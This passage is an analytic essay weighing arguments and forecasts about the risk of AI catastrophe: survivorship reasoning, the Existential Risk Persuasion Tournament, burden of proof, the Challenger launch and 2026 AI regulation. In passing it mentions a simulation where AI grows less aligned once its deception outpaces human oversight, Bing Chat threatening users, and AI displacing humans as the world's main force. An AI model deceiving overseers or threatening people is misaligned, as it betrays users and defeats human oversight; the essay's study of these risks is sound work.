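Extending the same curve to an event that kills everyone would give a chance of about 2% per century, but this extends the curve too far, as titotal did with the terrorism data. In the fossil record, species last about a million years on average, which implies an extinction risk of about 0.01% per century. This base rate covers only natural extinctions and gives no information about the risk from new technology.

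All 11 of Steinhardt's events were epidemics, wars or famines, and he did not identify a new technology as the direct cause of any of them. He took this as a reason to lower the prior for AI. But he also noticed that the things that did the most damage to people or other species were either very large to begin with, like a change in climate, or could become large. Germs and invasive species copy themselves, and people coordinate in groups. AI systems can do both, and almost no earlier technology could do either. Steinhardt therefore expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe on this scale within 25 years.

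Steinhardt's method does not settle which past cases AI should be compared with, because he still had to judge how much the shared features matter. But he chose those features by studying real catastrophes, which makes them harder to tailor to a conclusion about AI. The 10 points he added for AI are his own opinion, not a result from the historical record.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

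Any civilisation that can look back over its history has survived so far, however lucky it was. Some people conclude from this that our survival is no evidence of safety.

Past survival can be evidence of safety even though we could never observe our own extinction. Suppose a castaway eats one unfamiliar mushroom a day. At first he thinks it equally likely that the mushrooms are harmless or that each one has a 10% chance of killing him. He can never observe that a mushroom has killed him, but if he is still alive after 30 days, his credence that they are dangerous should fall from 50% to about 4%, because he would probably have died by then if they were.

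Humanity's case may differ from the castaway's, because he already existed when he ate the first mushroom. If the printing press had killed everyone, nobody alive today would have been born to think about it. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the American collider's safety argument for a similar reason. Philosophers still disagree about how to treat such evidence.

Suppose it is equally likely that major inventions carry no risk of extinction or that each carries a 1% risk. If they are risky, the chance of surviving a hundred of them is 37%. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the credence that inventions are risky should fall from 50% to 27%. If survival is not evidence, the credence stays at 50%. Whether survival counts as evidence therefore changes the answer by about a factor of two, much less than the choice between inventions and successor species as the reference class does.

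People can also look for smaller catastrophes, which would have left survivors to record them. If inventions often came close to ending humanity, history should contain several that killed a tenth or a half of the population, and Steinhardt found none. This is one of the better arguments for the optimists. Its weakness is that some technologies may threaten extinction without causing a smaller catastrophe first. Nuclear weapons have not killed a tenth of humanity, but death tolls are a poor measure of danger because they leave out near misses. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether to believe it.

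### Rules that are nearly always right

Alexander raised a different problem in the Astral Codex Ten essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*. A security guard at a shop that nobody wants to rob learns that the noises he hears are always the wind, so he stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock that has "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it and be just as well protected.

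In another of Alexander's examples, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Some of her advisers study the lava for faint warning signs, and others secretly consult a rock with the words "The volcano is not erupting" written on it. The chance of no eruption in 50 years is 95%, so the advisers with the rock will probably have perfect records for their whole careers. If an honest adviser sees a sign that is ten times as likely in a year with an eruption as in a year without one, the chance of an eruption that year rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The adviser is right to raise the alarm, even though about 99 out of 100 such alarms will be false.

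Mowshowitz defended the rock in *Rock is Strong*, arguing that a guard who thinks every noise has a 50% chance of being a burglar would do a much better job with the rock on his desk, provided he still got up when he heard breaking glass. Mowshowitz also thought that a futurist who always predicts no change would not win forecasting contests, because one confident "no" about an event that happened would ruin the score.

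Past survival is best used as a low starting estimate of the risk, which people should move away from when they have evidence that the present case is unusual. The rule can't show whether AI is unusual, because it gives the same answer every time. A sceptic who cites it against every argument about AI, without checking whether the argument is any good, is using the rule as the guard did.

### Warnings before an unknown threshold

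A long list of failed predictions still seems to count against the people who made them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander imagined a patient who wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug. The doctor warns that nobody knows whether the dose is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

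The doctor said only that any particular dose might be fatal, not that it would be. Alexander thinks AI is similar. He would be surprised if AI never became dangerous, for example if it still could not hack important systems in 2500, so the question is when it will become dangerous. It makes sense to check at every step, even though the first few checks will probably find nothing.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how many safe doses it should take, if the drug really is harmless, before the doctor admits to having been wrong. Suppose the doctor is initially 50% confident that the drug is harmless at all of ten increasing doses. If it is dangerous, the fatal dose is equally likely to be any of the ten.

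| Safe doses so far | Credence that one of the remaining doses is fatal | Chance that the next dose is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The reader and Alexander are both right. Each safe dose should make the doctor less worried about the drug as a whole. But the next dose becomes more dangerous, because if there is a threshold, the patient must be getting closer to it. This depends on where the doctor expects the threshold to be. If the doctor initially thought it was most likely at a low dose, each safe dose could make the next one less worrying.

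None of this excuses people who made confident predictions that failed. If a doctor gave each dose a 50% chance of being fatal and the patient survived ten of them, the probability of that happening was about one in a thousand by the doctor's own estimate. That doctor should lose credibility, and so should anyone who said that a particular AI system would probably cause a catastrophe when it did not. Someone who said there was a 2% chance should lose little. Alexander's argument also shows only that AI will probably become dangerous in some way, and a system that helps criminals break into banks is far less dangerous than one that could end humanity.

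### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, was the largest attempt to get people with different starting points to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and asked them about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments and, on the long-term questions, for correctly predicting what other participants would say. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000.

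*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary, gives the medians for all causes. The table also includes figures for AI, where "experts" means AI experts. The fourth row shows tournament forecasts only from participants who answered a later survey. The last row shows their answers to that survey.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
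| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI, survey respondents only | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction, assuming AGI by 2070, from the survey | 1% | 6% |

Alexander noticed that the two groups mostly agreed on questions with a historical record, such as global temperatures, and disagreed most about AI. One would expect this pattern if they were competent forecasters who had to choose their own reference class when there was no historical one.

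Many participants argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard. About ten thousand people live in tribes with little or no contact with the outside world, which is twice the tournament's threshold for extinction, and an AI might have no more reason to hunt them down than to exterminate raccoons. This is a good reason to give extinction a low probability, but it doesn't lower the probability that humanity permanently loses its power, which the tournament did not ask about.

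Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, wrote that this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. They thought it made more sense if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and overestimated how worried other people were.

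The experts may not have been typical. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, suggested that it was the superforecasters who lacked knowledge. In an account Alexander quotes, he wrote that he had met no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that many superforecasters suspected the recent progress in AI was hype.

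In response to the tournament, Alexander lowered his estimate from 33% to between 20 and 25%, which is still far above either group's median. He found it hard to defer to people whose arguments he had read and thought poor.

The institute's smaller joint project the following spring ruled out some simple explanations for the deadlock. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to pay attention to AI, not because of anything the sceptics had told them.

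The two sides were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group expected this in 2045. So the sceptics did not think humanity's long survival made it safe indefinitely. Their low estimate for this century depends heavily on the belief that change will be slow.

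### How the forecasts of AI progress have scored

By September 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of the 38 were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and AI did better on all four than most participants had expected.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
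| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvements in language models produced all four events, so they favour the experts by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 they would if they were unrelated.

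The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all the scored questions. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts predicted that machines would be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The experts may expect more change than superforecasters do, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on the climate. The institute found no correlation between a participant's accuracy and their view of the long-term risks.

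AI has continued to advance faster than most people predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. That was more than most forecasters expected, but AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

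The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, but AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most and experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He also found that the boldest forecasts came from people in the industry and tended to predict developments too early. The results in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) fit that pattern. Four of the five famous predictions it had settled by September did not come true, including that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that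 AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. These failures are little evidence against Todd's finding that superforecasters, the public and experts underestimated AI, because the site selects the highest-profile predictions and five is a very small sample.

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd could not tell whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace. He attributes his forecasting mistakes to often guessing halfway between the two, when progress in fact stayed fast. In status-quo reasoning, "no change" can mean that AI stays as good as it is now or that it keeps improving at the same rate, and only the second was a good forecast.

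### From faster progress to catastrophe

The forecasting record is mostly about how soon someone will build very powerful AI, not whether it would then cause a catastrophe, so people who underestimated AI have not necessarily underestimated the danger. The superforecasters who answered the survey after the tournament gave extinction a median probability of 0.225%, which rose to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. If their only mistake was to doubt that AGI would arrive in time, correcting it would raise their estimate to about 1%, well below Alexander's 20 to 25%. In the joint project, both sides thought there was about a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100, but their estimates of the chance that it would end in catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

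Faster progress may also make powerful AI more dangerous, because people would have less time to find and fix problems. The experts on the institute's 2026 panel thought a disaster by 2100 was five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Sceptics who relied on slow change therefore have some reason to raise their estimates, though by less than their mistaken forecasts about benchmarks might suggest. Even in 2023, they expected centuries to pass between AI outperforming people at most mental work and AI becoming the main force in the world, and results on mathematics tests can't show whether they were right.

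Fast progress without a catastrophe is also evidence for the optimists, and its strength depends on how much of the danger the pessimists expected by now. Suppose someone had a 10% credence that AI would eventually cause a catastrophe. If they thought half of that danger would come before AI reached its present level, their credence should now be about 5%. If they thought only a twentieth would, it should be about 9.5%. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, so humanity's survival to 2026 doesn't test their view.

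Todd adds that most forecasters were right to expect that AI would have had no large effect on economic output or employment by now. A sceptic can take this as a sign that the world changes slowly even when the technology changes quickly. A pessimist can reply that the economy would look much the same in the years before AI could run it without people.

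## Who has to prove what

Fast progress without a catastrophe fits both views, so optimists and pessimists each tend to say that the other side has to prove its case. This burden of proof can be epistemic, about what to believe when neither side has proof, or practical, about who has to justify acting and what happens if they can't.

In a criminal trial, the burden of proof is separate from the probability of guilt. A juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still vote to acquit, because the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but the juror has no reason to lower the 80% estimate. The rule exists because most people think convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one, so it isn't evidence about what this defendant did.

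Arguments about AI often shift from one burden of proof to the other. Cowen's 2023 essay on Marginal Revolution began with a claim about belief, that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, and ended with advice to go ahead. In his podcast interview that May, Cowen said both that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case and that they were too willing to reduce freedom. They could be too willing to reduce freedom even if their case were convincing. But the lack of a convincing case does not show that restrictions are a mistake, since people often take precautions against dangers they think unlikely.

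People who worry about AI catastrophe make the opposite mistake when they treat the size of a loss as a reason to expect it. A fire would cost a family far more than a burst pipe. That is a good reason to insure the house, but it doesn't make a fire more likely.

### What "no evidence" means

In his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander rejected the rule that an unproven danger has a probability of zero. His example was the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when doctors found no study of whether the new coronavirus could spread between people and told the public to relax because there was no evidence that it did. When asked for evidence that it could *not* spread, they said they didn't need any, because no spread was the null hypothesis.

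A null hypothesis is the assumption, usually that nothing interesting is happening, that researchers keep until a study gives them reason to drop it. Scott Alexander's *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication*, published on Astral Codex Ten, explains why this convention is a poor guide to belief. Probably nobody ever examined Henry VIII's spleen, but everyone should believe he had one. Few of us believe the hundreds of people who say that aliens abducted them, although their reports are evidence of a kind. Without a study, what to believe depends on the prior, which is how likely the claim seemed before any testing. Alexander suspects that an untested drug does not cure cancer, because most things don't.

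Finding no evidence of danger is informative if someone has looked in the right place. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that an AI system is dangerous, and a test would catch a dangerous system half the time and never flag a safe one. If the system passes, your estimate should fall to about 5%. If nobody runs the test, it should stay at 10%. A journalist could truthfully report "no evidence of danger" in both cases.

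So neither side wins by default in the argument about what to believe. People without proof still have priors, and, as Garfinkel noticed, some start with high ones and others with low ones. Disputes about who bears the epistemic burden are usually disputes about these priors.

### Cowen's demand for a model

Cowen puts the burden of proof on those who worry about AI catastrophe, asking them for a mathematical model. The forum post *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* quotes his remarks from a podcast. He said he had asked many well-informed people for a model of how the world is supposed to end, and had concluded that nobody had made one in 20 years of serious discussion. He pointed out that people can examine the models for Covid-19 and climate change, decide whether they like them and test them against data. He invited the worriers to join "the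 discourse of science" by producing models that can be examined in the same way.

Some readers replied that models already existed. One cited Carlsmith's six premises but doubted that Cowen would like them. Another had built a simple simulation in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. According to its maker, Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence. That seems fair, because the result follows from the maker's assumptions about deception and oversight.

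Economists have since produced work closer to what he may have had in mind. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses the race to build AGI among rivals who would all suffer if it went wrong. Growiec and Prettner compare scenarios ranging from extinction to abundance. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Faster, Please!, they use "p(doom)" to mean the chance of extinction once superintelligent AI has arrived. Economists can use models like these to work out what rational people would do if that chance were 1% or 20%, but they can't estimate the chance itself because nobody has the data.

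Cowen's request is useful because building a model requires people to state their assumptions, but it is hard to reconcile with his agnosticism. One reader, who had a low opinion of research on AI risk, argued that any mathematical model at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge". The phrase comes from Hayek, the economist whose outlook Cowen had urged on people worried about AI two months earlier. If Hayek's warning applies to AI, we should expect to lack a good model whether or not AI is dangerous, so the lack of one is not evidence of safety.

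We also lack a tested model of how a nuclear war would start. Physicists can model the explosions, but governments rely on war games and expert judgement to anticipate what frightened leaders would decide. Yet few people conclude from this that the chance of nuclear war is negligible.

### "Extraordinary claims"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen appeals to the familiar rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used AI systems to extract the premises behind what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI, and this rule was one of Andreessen's.

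This is sound as a rule about belief if "extraordinary" means the claim has a very low prior. To reach 50%, someone who starts at one in a million needs evidence that is a million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, while someone who starts at 10% needs evidence only nine times as likely. The rule doesn't determine which prior is right, so Andreessen needs a separate argument that an AI catastrophe is extraordinary.

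He gave one in a June 2023 essay for a16z, the investment firm he co-founded. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill us a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and has no more wants than a toaster. But in the same essay he described AI as quite possibly the most important thing our civilisation has ever created. If readers accept that, they can hardly find it extraordinary to claim that AI will have enormous effects, only that those effects will be terrible. Pessimists think the extraordinary claim is that people will keep control of machines that outthink them.

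Andreessen also asked what testable hypothesis the worriers had, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that we were entering a danger zone. He said the usual answer was "You can't prove it won't happen!" He is right that this answer is not evidence of danger. But his own prediction that AI will not destroy the world is just as hard to test in advance, and he states it with complete confidence.

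His other main objection was that a precautionary stance might require large-scale violence, including air strikes on data centres. That would be a strong reason to reject such a policy, but it has no bearing on how likely a catastrophe is.

Podcast guests may feel that the burden of proof falls on pessimists. Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones, and suggested that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. The difference is small, though, and comes from a single podcast.

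### The burden on people who would limit freedom

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would disadvantage companies and users who benefit from open models to guard against a speculative future danger.

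They therefore expect people who want restrictions to answer the charge that forecasters exaggerate the risk. They add that if anyone demanded restrictions because the risk was low, those low estimates would need the same scrutiny.

This is a reasonable way to assess a proposed law but a poor way to estimate a probability. A reader who hears only why forecasters might exaggerate will probably settle on too low an estimate. The argument also assumes that leaving developers alone is neutral. If AI is dangerous, developers are exposing everyone else to a risk without their consent, and a reasonable person can reject the belief that the risk is small enough to impose. The principle then protects both the developer's freedom and the bystander's safety, and it doesn't settle which should take priority.

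### Asking developers to prove safety

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe would put the burden of proof on developers, as the law does with drug companies, which must show regulators that a medicine is safe before selling it. Some versions of this demand are impossible to meet. According to Koçak and colleagues, Yampolskiy argues that guaranteeing the safety of a superintelligence would mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He may be right that nobody can do this, but no engineer can guarantee that a bridge will never fall either, so a workable rule has to specify how much risk is acceptable.

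The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to write such a rule. Governments adopted the usual version at the 1992 Earth Summit, as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. This version doesn't require anyone to prove that an activity is safe.

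A group of scientists and activists went further in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, which put the burden of proof on those who want to carry out an activity. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) applies this rule to AGI. It argues that general intelligence may have done more harm than good to the species that evolved it, and that AGI's supporters should therefore have to show that its risks are manageable. If the evolutionary argument works, it is a reason to think AGI is more likely to be dangerous. Whether it also justifies stopping developers until they have proved their case depends on what would be lost by stopping them.

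The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made that objection to the strong principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions have dangers of their own, so a rule against every serious danger forbids them too. A government that blocks nuclear power may burn more coal, and a regulator that holds back a new drug until it has more data leaves some patients to die without it. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people look at one danger and overlook the others. A halt to AI could delay cures or let a less careful country take the lead.

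Sunstein still supported a narrower precautionary rule for catastrophes, one that considers what precautions cost and what risks they create. People worried about AI catastrophe can therefore accept his objection and still argue for a particular safeguard, provided they compare it with the alternatives.

### The *Challenger* launch

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the two sides should face different standards. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in which the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He thought *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss leading AI scientists' concerns with the certainty required.

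Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency-room doctors treat many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. Both set the burden of proof to avoid the more harmful mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor would require strong evidence before restricting AI, much as a court does before convicting someone. Price would take precautions before the danger is proven, as a doctor does when a patient has chest pain.

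His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had warned his managers six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe. On the eve of the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours against going ahead. Their managers agreed at first, but approved the launch after one NASA official said he was "appalled" and another asked whether he was supposed to wait until April.

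Boisjoly later told the commission that investigated the accident that engineers, who normally had to show that a launch was safe, had to prove that night that it was unsafe. They had worrying data but no proof. The normal rule would have served NASA better even if the seals had been likely to hold, because waiting for a warmer day would have done so little harm.

NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Before its fatal launch, *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster. Even if the engineers were right, there was a 91% chance of nine safe flights, so that record gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure.

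Price acknowledges that the comparison with AI is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built AGI and AI experts disagree about the danger. Another difference affects the practical burden. NASA knew the weather would warm up and make the seals safer, but nobody knows how long AI developers would have to wait or what they would need to learn in the meantime.

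Price also considers the objection that his principle would let anyone stop anything by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets money from someone by promising an enormous reward. Price answers that we should rely on people with expertise, and that the probabilities they give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor call those estimates guesses, so his answer will persuade only readers who give the estimates some weight.

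Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten our species. Using this limit to decide whether to take the danger seriously demands little, since that may only mean paying people to study it. But requiring proof that the risk is below the limit before building such AI would block it, because nobody has that evidence.

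Price shifts slightly towards a claim about what we should believe when he concludes that we should be sceptical of experts who dismiss the danger. The harm that would follow if they were wrong is a good reason to check their reasoning more carefully, but it does not make that reasoning any less likely to be right.

### Waiting for evidence

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy usually put the burden on people who want regulation. When California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues in reply that too high a standard of evidence can stop governments from getting the evidence they need.

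Casper and colleagues compare such calls with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. They print both remarks beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047 and ask readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to think that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

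These examples show that companies can exploit a demand for evidence, but they are weaker support for acting without any. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was resisting existing evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. Casper and colleagues also chose cases in which the alarm was justified, but a government that acted on every alarm would also have acted on Ehrlich's mistaken forecast of mass starvation.

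Their argument about who holds the evidence is better. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If the public has to prove that AI is dangerous, it may need records that developers have good reason not to create, let alone release.

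Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce information. Their 15 proposals include registering the most capable models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

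Some critics fear that rules like these would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that if that happened, it would be because the information persuaded lawmakers. That is probably too optimistic about lawmaking, but the alternative would be to keep the information from the public in case people reacted badly.

### Policies for many estimates

Casper and colleagues name Narayanan and Kapoor among the people who want strong evidence before governments act, but the two groups agree on a good deal. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly enough for people to adapt, as they did to electricity. They recognise that they could be wrong, and that a policy designed for one future might do harm in another. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few companies might look sensible to someone who fears a superintelligence, but if AI is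 a normal technology, the restriction would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few systems that could all fail.

They recommend resilience instead, which means preparing to cope with surprises without predicting them. They favour early-warning systems, better defences against cyberattacks, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which they expect to help however AI develops. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right, and none of these policies requires people to agree on a probability of catastrophe.

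Narayanan and Kapoor asked for policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their earlier essay asked whether the policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. Incident reporting is clearly useful even if the risk is negligible, but it may be far from enough if the chance of catastrophe is 20%. Governments would then need to know whether more expensive measures are worthwhile.

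### When a precaution is worth its cost

American courts have a rule of thumb for when failing to take a precaution is negligent. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand held that it is negligent if the burden of the precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the loss, L. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this formula, B < PL, to AI, where B is the burden of safeguards such as content filters and human oversight.

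Most precautions remove only part of a risk, so the comparison should include the share removed. A precaution pays for itself, on average, if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe without the precaution, *r* the share of that chance it removes, *L* the loss and *c* the cost. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and removes a fifth of the risk of losing 1,000. It is worth having if *p* is above 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1,000), or 0.5%.

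The threshold rises if the safeguard delays AI and the delay has its own dangers, such as a pandemic that AI would have helped prevent.

| The safeguard | Total cost | Share of risk removed | Worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no side effects | 1 | 20% | 0.5% |
| Also gives up benefits worth 4 | 5 | 20% | 2.5% |
| Also adds a 0.1% chance of a different loss of 1,000 | 2 | 20% | 1% |
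| Also adds a 1% chance of a different loss of 1,000 | 11 | 20% | 5.5% |
| Loses half its effect because a less careful rival gains ground | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Loses all its effect for that reason | 1 | 0% | Never |

In the last row, the safeguard is a waste however likely a catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim, that restrictions would probably increase the risk. If they are right, even someone with a 50% credence in catastrophe should oppose those restrictions.

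The threshold in the first row falls within the range of estimates that people give. In the Forecasting Research Institute's joint project, the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. At 0.12%, the safeguard would be worth having only if it cost less than 0.24, while at 20% it would be worth up to 40. The two groups could therefore agree on a safeguard that cost less than 0.24 without settling their disagreement, but they would have to settle it or compromise if the cost were between 0.24 and 40.

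People who refuse to give a probability face the same difficulty. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes it in a debate about whether AI systems can suffer. A common proposal is to take precautions once the probability of suffering passes some threshold, but we can't confidently apply that rule if we are too uncertain to say which side of the threshold an AI system is on. For AI catastrophe, a credence that ranges from 1% to 50% supports the safeguard in the first row but doesn't settle whether to adopt the one with a threshold of 5.5%.

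### Who carries the burden in late 2026

AI companies have begun to accept part of the practical burden of proof. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes the company's use of safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to make such cases. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release.

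OpenAI's staff write the arguments, and the company decides whether they are good enough. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) criticises safety frameworks in general because the developer chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards, so the party whose conduct is in question also decides which risks society should tolerate. A safety case is also an argument, and Ord and colleagues showed that readers have to allow for the chance that an argument is flawed.

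Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants outsiders to do more of the work of assessing risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would apply even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

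David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Andreessen made a similar charge in 2023 when he compared some supporters of AI regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. A company may well gain from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, which is a reason to examine the rules closely but does not show that the danger is small.

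Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which was law on 4 December 2026. Transformer (December 2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they divide the burden differently:

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The developer would have to satisfy the regulator first.
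- **The FRONTIER Act**, which Representative Lori Trahan has revised, sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers could go ahead unless the government stepped in.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable if their models harm third parties in ways they did not intend. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

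Liability works well for ordinary accidents because companies take care to avoid paying damages. It is a weak safeguard against extinction because no one would survive to sue.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the United States fully met only one of their 15 goals, by setting up a national AI safety institute, while the European Union met nine. The states have moved faster than the federal government, mostly with process rules. The year after his veto, California's governor, Newsom, signed a lighter law, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028,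 as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of these three state laws requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

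## Whether new evidence can narrow the estimates

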